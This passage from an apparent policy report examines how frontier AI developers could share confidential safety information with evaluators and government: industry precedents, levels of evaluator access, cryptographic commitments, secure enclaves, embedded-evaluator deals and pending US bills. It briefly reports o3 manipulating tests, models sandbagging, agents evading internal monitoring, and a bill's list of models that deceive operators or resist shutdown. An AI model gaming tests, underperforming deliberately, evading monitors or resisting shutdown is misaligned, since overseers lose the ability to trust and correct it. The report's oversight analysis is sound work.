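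It is hard to judge how well either law works because the inventions and the reasons for hiding them stay secret. The known failures mostly involve ideas that other people could develop independently. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, then lifted it after protests. In 1979 it won a temporary court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

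### Aviation incident reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system and can suspend a pilot's licence, but reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

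People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA cannot use a report against the person who filed it, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will waive the fine or suspension, provided the person reported within ten days, had no violation in the previous five years, and did not act deliberately. Airlines can also usually avoid a fine by reporting their own violation and fixing the cause. A federal law lets the FAA keep voluntary submissions confidential.

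NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that aviation workers trust the system. It is less clear how much safer the system has made flying, because aircraft and training improved over the same period. The reports are also not a random sample, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how common a mistake is.

The Southwest Airlines case shows how the bargain for companies can go wrong. In March 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights before Southwest inspected them and found cracks in six. The public learned of this in 2008, after two FAA inspectors complained.

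A regulator can also overlook a pattern in its own data. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between planes and helicopters there since October 2021.

### RAND's lessons, tested against the cases

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares US programmes that make companies meet security standards in industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care. It concludes that such a programme needs a capable lead body, clear requirements, and ways to verify compliance and enforce the rules. It also recommends that demands be proportionate to each company's risk and resources, and that officials consult the people affected. Its cases include the chemical plant programme but not bank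 supervision or aviation reporting, so those two are a useful test of its conclusions.

The best-supported lesson is that officials cannot rely on companies to certify themselves. When the health department began auditing how hospitals and insurers protected patients' data, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019 auditors found that defence contractors had not consistently adopted required security controls, and the Pentagon later required outside assessments for many contractors. EPA's denials and the gaps at chemical plants are further evidence of this. California, New York and the EU still depend mainly on summaries and documents that AI developers write themselves.

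Checking compliance takes people and money. The Pentagon agency that inspects how contractors handle classified information carried out over 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025 and recorded more than 800 violations, according to GAO's *Improved Risk Management and Stakeholder Engagement Needed* (2026). It had over 470 staff for this work and spent more than $160 million, about 16 times CAISI's annual budget.

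The RAND study by Mitch and colleagues found that regulators seldom punish companies and usually give them time to fix faults. This keeps companies cooperative, but it also led officials to let known dangers continue at Silicon Valley Bank and Southwest. The study also lists public exposure of violations as a way to make companies comply. A confidential system gives up much of that pressure, so it needs firm repair deadlines to compensate.

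RAND's four elements do not include the regulator's own security, even though CISA's database held information on the weak points of thousands of dangerous sites. They also do not address what should happen to that information when a programme ends. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that too little public data exists to say which programmes produce the best security.

### How far the precedents fit frontier AI

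| System | What AI regulators could borrow | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | Reading sensitive records at the developer and taking few copies away | No US law gives officials access, and few have the skills |
| Chemical secrecy claims | Making developers justify each claim and renew it | A review can take longer than the secret stays valuable |
| Chemical plant security | One protected category for security plans, backed by inspections | A central file could guide thieves to model weights |
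| Secrecy orders and restricted data | Blocking publication of a specific finding that would help build weapons | Rivals may discover the same thing independently |
| Aviation reporting | Reporting near misses to a body that cannot punish | There are few penalties to waive, and reports are hard to make anonymous |

The small number of frontier developers makes their reports easier to check. If the 15 or fewer companies covered by the Commerce Department's proposed rule had each filed four reports a year, officials would have had at most 60 to read annually, whereas EPA received about 240 confidentiality cases a month. Mitch and colleagues also expect that having few developers could allow closer, more tailored oversight. But the small number would make anonymity harder to protect, because a report about an unreleased model's hacking abilities might fit only two or three companies, whereas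 NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands.

AI is changing quickly, which is a reason not to copy most of these systems directly. Ten years of secrecy may suit a chemical formula, but most training methods would lose their value sooner. The rules can also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a finding that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Aviation's ten-day window for reports fits AI better, because a warning is most useful while other developers can still avoid the same mistake.

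Government expertise varies with the subject. Nuclear secrecy was workable partly because the government had built the first weapons and employed many of the people who understood them. The government has similar expertise in hacking and weapons, but private companies lead in training AI models. Bank examiners can draw on thousands of colleagues and a long history of failed banks. Anthropic has compared the embedded evaluators it hosts to resident bank examiners, but the evaluators work there by agreement and cannot order the company to fix anything.

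Secrecy orders are the poorest fit because they apply only to inventors who seek patents, and AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets. A rule modelled on restricted data would avoid that problem but could cover ordinary research, because the same training method may improve a model's coding, chemistry and hacking. Compensation could also be very expensive if the government stopped a company from using a valuable method.

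Aviation's immunity would also need adjusting. Pilots report partly to avoid losing their licences, but frontier developers face few federal penalties that an agency could offer to waive. Aviation's practice of collecting near misses is more useful. A similar system for AI would have called for a report on the Hugging Face hack, which a state official said fell below California's threshold, and for earlier reports on models that had almost escaped their tests.

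The strongest reason to collect little information is that it could be valuable to whoever steals it. Model weights would be worth far more to a thief than a plant's fence plans, and officials rarely need the weights. If officials read records on the developer's premises, as examiners do at banks, the most valuable files stay where they are. Some risk remains because examiners write down what they find. The intruders whose access to the Comptroller of the Currency's email came to light in 2025 could read what its staff had written about banks' finances.

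## Can a model be checked without handing over its secrets?

Bank examiners read a bank's records on site and take few copies away. Some frontier developers now let outside evaluators do something similar, though only by agreement. Evaluators can establish more when they have greater access, but the developer then has to trust them with more of its secrets.

### Four levels of access

In the shallowest kind of test, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers through the same interface that the company's customers use. The answers reveal little about how the developer built the model. Breaking into a test network proves that the model can do it, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because more attempts or better tools might have succeeded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had this problem in spring 2025 with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI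 partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more effort to produce higher scores. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and concluded that testing before release was not enough on its own to manage risk.

At the next level, the developer switches off the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that organisations testing its models for cyber and biological risks used versions with and without safeguards. The gap between the results shows how much the safeguards help. Several of the organisations were also able to read the model's reasoning traces and look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. But these tests can't show how the developer trained the model or what the model does inside the company.

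An evaluator needs internal records to check a developer's account of its models' risks. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, so METR could judge whether the public version left out anything important. METR also obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and it acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

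Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) reviewed non-public evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report, and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

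Testing a company's working systems can expose faults that are missing from its documents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reports that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. The researchers could not have discovered this by sending prompts through the public interface.

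The deepest level is employee-like access, which lets evaluators look for evidence that the company did not think to offer. Six METR employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can follow up a surprising result by asking the engineer who produced it. But they cannot prove that nobody has hidden anything. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

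### Fixing a report's content with a cryptographic commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a report secret now and prove later that nobody has altered it. It relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

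The developer picks a long random number, *r*, and hashes it with its finished report, *m*, to get *c* = H(*r*, *m*). It publishes *c* somewhere that records the date. Months later, it gives *r* and *m* to an official, who computes the hash again. If the result equals *c*, the report has not changed since that date.

The random number *r* prevents guessing. If the developer hashed only the number of successful attacks out of ten, a rival could hash the eleven possible answers and see which one matched.

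A developer can also commit to each passage separately, then reveal one passage without the others. This would suit the redaction rules in California and New York, which require companies to keep the full text for five years. Officials currently have no easy way to tell whether a company has edited that text since publishing the redacted version, but they could check if the company had also published a hash of each redacted passage.

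A commitment does not show that a report is true or complete. A developer could commit to a false test score, or leave out the finding that its monitoring missed three attacks. It could also commit to two versions and later reveal the more flattering one, unless the rules allow only one commitment per report. A commitment also cannot force the developer to reveal the report, so officials would still need legal power to demand it.

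A hash commitment to a model's weights is harder to use. It could show that two files are identical, but an evaluator who sends prompts to the developer's servers can't see which file produced the answers. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. A hacking test can involve thousands of answers from a much larger model, so the method is not yet practical for frontier evaluations.

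Hugging Face publishes hashes of openly available weights so that users can check their downloads. Frontier developers do not appear to publish cryptographic commitments to their confidential safety reports, although doing so would take very little effort.

### Running a test in a secure computing environment

Sometimes both sides have something to hide. The developer wants to protect its weights, while the evaluator wants to protect its test questions. A secure computing environment can protect both:

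1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what may leave the environment, such as one score for each subject.
2. A specialised processor loads the program into encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
3. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key protected inside the hardware. This step is called attestation.
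4. Both sides check the signature to confirm that the agreed program is running. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed scores and deletes everything else.

Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether the test was good. The evaluator also needs to know that the developer supplied the right model. It would help if the developer committed to the weights by publishing their hash, because the program could then check the supplied weights against it. The agreed result must also contain little information, since someone who could run the test many times and read detailed answers might learn a lot about the model.

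The hardware is also vulnerable. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from Intel processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer has if the test runs in its own data centre. In that case, the evaluator's questions are at greater risk than the weights. Using a neutral data centre would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to send its encrypted weights there.

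OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, has tried this approach with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small public model as a stand-in. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it on an unreleased frontier model. It suits tests with fixed questions and numerical results. It would have been much less useful for the review of Opus 4.6, where the main question was whether a survey of 16 people supported Anthropic's conclusion.

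### The dispute over publication

Developers have relied mainly on contracts to protect their secrets from evaluators. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treated any output from an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

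In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' sources, the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

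The account rests on anonymous sources, but the companies' replies support part of it. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It normally redacts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the redactions are extensive. The sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

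The fear of leaks is reasonable, because some training secrets are short enough for a person to remember. But developers accept a similar risk whenever one of their researchers leaves for a competitor. Secrets could also leak from an evaluator's computers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they accessed no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. Keeping sensitive files on the developer's own equipment reduces this danger.

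The proposed restrictions would make evaluations less informative. Engineers may speak less freely about a safety problem if a colleague is listening. A bar on working at two developers would also require METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, to use separate teams. People who have worked inside two companies are well placed to notice when one has unusually weak safeguards.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

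Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

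On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for studying how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, which includes source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI gives each assessor only what it agrees the assessor's evaluation needs.

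| Evaluator | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | METR publishes its results, with any redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, studied by six staff over four months | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception, studied over six weeks | One report, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
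| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second test of its monitoring planned | METR publishes independently, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company's earlier principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication.

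Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, bar OpenAI from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents a careless remark from appearing as fact. It also gives OpenAI a way to hold back an honest employee's account, although Apollo can tell readers that the company declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

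*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the tightest restriction. Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

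In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme gives them less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, and it expects to negotiate a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz still considers the agreements valuable because nobody forced OpenAI to make them.

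### When a secret is also evidence of risk

Deeper access does not guarantee that the public sees more evidence. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

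METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and publicly disagreed with part of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

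Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the assessment. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers which important evidence it was unable to discuss, although some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

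The conflict was unusually sharp because the risk in question was the speed of research itself. To show that AI is speeding up a company's work, an evaluator may need to reveal which tasks the company has automated and how much it gained, which a rival could use to decide what to automate first. A hacking score is much easier to separate from the method that produced it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers, shows that some subjects cause less trouble. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

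In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators' verdicts are a poor substitute for published evidence. A financial auditor can check accounts against established rules, but Cotra points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Other researchers need the evidence to dispute the verdict and develop better methods. This argument applies strongly to the October assessment because its evidence could be read in many ways.

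Anthropic's safety reason for redacting it also has some merit. If publication helped competitors speed up their own research, it could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the same redactions, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

Under the current agreements, the developer decides what to redact, and the evaluator decides whether to tell readers that the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's complete findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but its job is to oversee the company, so it is not neutral between OpenAI and the public.

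An evaluator that depends on a developer for money may hesitate to challenge its redactions. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not rely on developers' money.

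A second evaluator could also read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with the first. If Anthropic had allowed this in October, readers would have had two independent judgements of the same evidence, and Anthropic's rivals would have learned little more.

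## Which designs for confidential reporting have been proposed?

Embedded evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them, and no federal law requires the evaluators or the developer to report the findings to the government. Since 2024, researchers, companies and members of Congress have designed channels for such reports. The designs differ on who must report and how soon, who else reads the report, and whether officials may use it against the company.

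### Two proposals from 2024

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers sort their information by subject and send each kind to different readers. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind. Developers would report on three subjects:

- **Development and deployment:** training methods, compute, planned training runs and how customers use the models. Only governments would receive this.
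- **Risks and harms:** test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive this.
- **Mitigations:** safeguards, monitoring, security standards and cases where these failed. The same three groups would receive this.

A developer would get other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. This rule would give companies a reason to take part even where no law requires it. The incentive would be weakest for the company with the most advanced model, because it would have more to report than the others and less to learn from their reports.

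Kolt and colleagues argue that the government bodies involved must be able to keep the information safe, understand it and act on it impartially. Cyber findings might go to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. Kolt and colleagues concede that some information belongs to more than one category. For example, a technique for making a model behave as intended is a safeguard, but it also makes the model more capable, so a rival that read about it could use it to improve a product.

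*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who could act on a warning. Its design borrows from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities to a clearinghouse inside the US government, which would pass important reports to "defenders", including government agencies, AI companies and the firms that rent out compute. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Each area of risk would have a lead agency responsible for responding.

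The main purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, learn of the capability. In one of the paper's two examples, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and works with the government to use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. The other example concerns an openly available biological design tool. No company can withdraw the tool, but early warning would still let governments track progress and prepare countermeasures.

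Parts of both proposals now exist, although they may have arisen independently. Trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 get early access to powerful models so they can repair their own systems, much like O'Brien's defenders. The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse collects software flaws that AI has found, but was not set up to collect reports on what models can do. Developers have also begun sharing warnings with each other, and one bill in Congress would require reports of near misses. The proposal to send confidential reports to a standing group of independent experts has made less progress. Evaluators such as METR negotiate access with each company.

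### The agreement among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) describes how the agreement works. Members may share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

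Recipients may use what they learn only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A member could use a rival's warning to design a better hacking test, but not to build a better product. That limit would be hard to enforce, because researchers who learn that a rival has achieved something know that it is worth attempting.

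Antitrust law is one reason for keeping the agreement narrow. Competitors who tell each other about unreleased models could be accused of coordinating their products or launch dates. The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 information-sharing Act probably covers sharing a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, but may not cover sharing the news that a model has become very good at hacking.

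According to the brief, companies will also share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The brief therefore recommends that taking part in a sharing forum should not trigger a duty to report to regulators. This is reasonable if it means that joining creates no new duties, but a company should not be able to avoid an existing duty by telling its rivals first.

The Frontier Model Forum wants compulsory reporting to have precise definitions and deadlines that do not assume the company has already found the cause. It would keep reporting of near misses voluntary. It also warns that requiring reports does not give the government the capacity to respond to them, and EPA's backlog of warnings about chemicals supports this.

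The Forum says that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but the brief does not describe any of them, so outsiders cannot judge how much members share. The agreement does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. It also does not cover sharing with the government, although the Forum is exploring how it might.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

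Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, 2026). The draft would give developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, including unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model and failure of its safeguards (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Large developers could also report confidentially on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget.

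Its confidentiality clause is strong but has two gaps. Information that companies give CAISI under the clause would be exempt from FOIA, CAISI could not publish it without the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. But the clause covers information provided for CAISI's listed duties, and a different section requires the incident reports, so it is unclear whether the clause protects them. The clause would also expire after three years with the rest of its section, which, unlike the 2015 Act, does not preserve protection for information that companies have already supplied.

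For the same three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this restriction could override three state laws on frontier developers.

In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is tougher in several ways. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Unlike in California, the theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control would also count without an injury, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack.

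Large developers would have to send the under secretary a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use and an unredacted copy of anything they published with redactions. The unredacted copies would address much of Hattingh's objection to the state laws. The under secretary could set procedures for redactions, but the bill itself provides a process for disputing them only in outside evaluators' reports.

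Those evaluators would be licensed organisations with access to unredacted records. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. The evaluator would report to the under secretary at least every six months, and within seven days if a new capability invalidated its earlier approval.

The bill protects evaluators' reports from public disclosure better than it protects developers' reports. Its FOIA exemption covers material supplied under the section on evaluators. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and the unredacted copies come under another section, which requires the department to limit access to staff who need to know. This would probably not satisfy Exemption 3, because a secrecy law passed since 2009 must expressly cite that exemption. The department would then have to rely on Exemption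 4 or classify the report. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the bill does not exempt their copies from state public records laws.

The FRONTIER Act would permanently bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The bar would cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, although states might argue that duties they already impose are not "new". States could still sue under general laws, such as the consumer and nuisance laws that California is using against OpenAI.

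### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shorter bill on 25 June. Under U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models and developers to cover, using thresholds based on capability or other measures. A covered developer would have seven days to report any of the following:

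- a model that tries to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or resist being shut down
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt
- capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the development of weapons
- evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
- a near miss that only luck or an outsider prevented from becoming one of these

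This list includes dangerous abilities as well as events, so a developer would not have to wait for something to go wrong before reporting. The item on AI research could cover some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. Developers could file incomplete reports and add to them later.

The bill has the clearest confidentiality rules of the three. Reports would be exempt from FOIA and from state and local public records laws. A company would keep its trade secret rights in what it submitted. Neither the report nor anything created solely to prepare it could serve as evidence against the company, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, which would have to follow the same rules.

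A large exception would still let agencies use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An official could argue that the exception allows another export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June. The bill would therefore protect a company from a fine based on its own report, but perhaps not from an order to withdraw the model.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would leave state reporting laws in place, so a developer might have to report the same incident to both the Commerce Department and California. In July, the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Moran was its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

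### Anthropic's draft

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to some congressional offices and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent" risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm that met SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

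That reporting rule applies only when an evaluator is present and the danger is imminent. A developer might learn months before the next assessment that its model could break into protected networks. At that assessment, the evaluator could still reasonably decide that a model kept inside the company posed no imminent danger.

The draft would also override some state laws, which Anthropic had urged Congress in June not to do without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That second claim is plausible, since Commerce restricted Anthropic's own models by letter in June without having to show a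 risk on that scale.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company's draft bill put its earlier proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise the draft. Dario Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read it and that his staff had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

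Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, although OpenAI had urged it to act before the session ended. Semafor quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as calling for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection".

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who reports | What, and how soon | Who receives it | Protection for secrets | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
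| Kolt and colleagues | Frontier developers, with access to others' reports as a reward | Training plans, test results, incidents and near misses, before and after release | Governments, with risks and safeguards also going to contributors and experts | Training details for governments only | Judge the risk and choose a response |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Developers and outside researchers, some by law | Dangerous capabilities, before the public knows | A federal clearinghouse, then defenders | Private channels until defenders have had time to act | Pass on important reports and respond to them |
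| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies, voluntarily | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities, when a member chooses | Other members | A contract with nine permitted uses | Use the information only for safety and security |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, by law | Incidents, within 15 days | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | A FOIA exemption and a ban on regulatory use, which may not cover incidents | Review each developer's report |
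| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, by law | Incidents within 72 hours, internal risks every three months | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Limited access, but a FOIA exemption only for evaluators' reports | Review each developer's report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers that Commerce designates, by law | Incidents, dangerous capabilities and near misses, within seven days | Commerce, which may share with other agencies | Exemptions from federal and state records laws, and limits on use against the company | Inform congressional leaders |

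### One discovery under three designs

On 1 March a very large developer finishes testing a new model and finds that the model can break into well-defended networks without help. The company plans to use it internally for six months and release it in September. The company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and Commerce has designated its model under the AI Incident Reporting Act.

| Who learns of it | Forum agreement | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
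|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Nothing, unless the developer volunteers it | A detailed description by 8 March | A summary of the risk by about the end of May, or sooner through an evaluator |
| Other developers | That the capability exists, if and when the developer chooses | Nothing automatically | Whatever appears in public reports |
| Congress | Nothing | Notice to ten leaders and committee chairs within 30 days, or 48 hours if serious harm is imminent | Nothing automatically, unless officials restrict the model |
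| State attorneys general | Nothing | Nothing automatically | The quarterly summary and evaluators' reports, if they opted in |
| The public | Nothing | Nothing | A redacted evaluator's report within 30 days of its delivery, and a release report in September |

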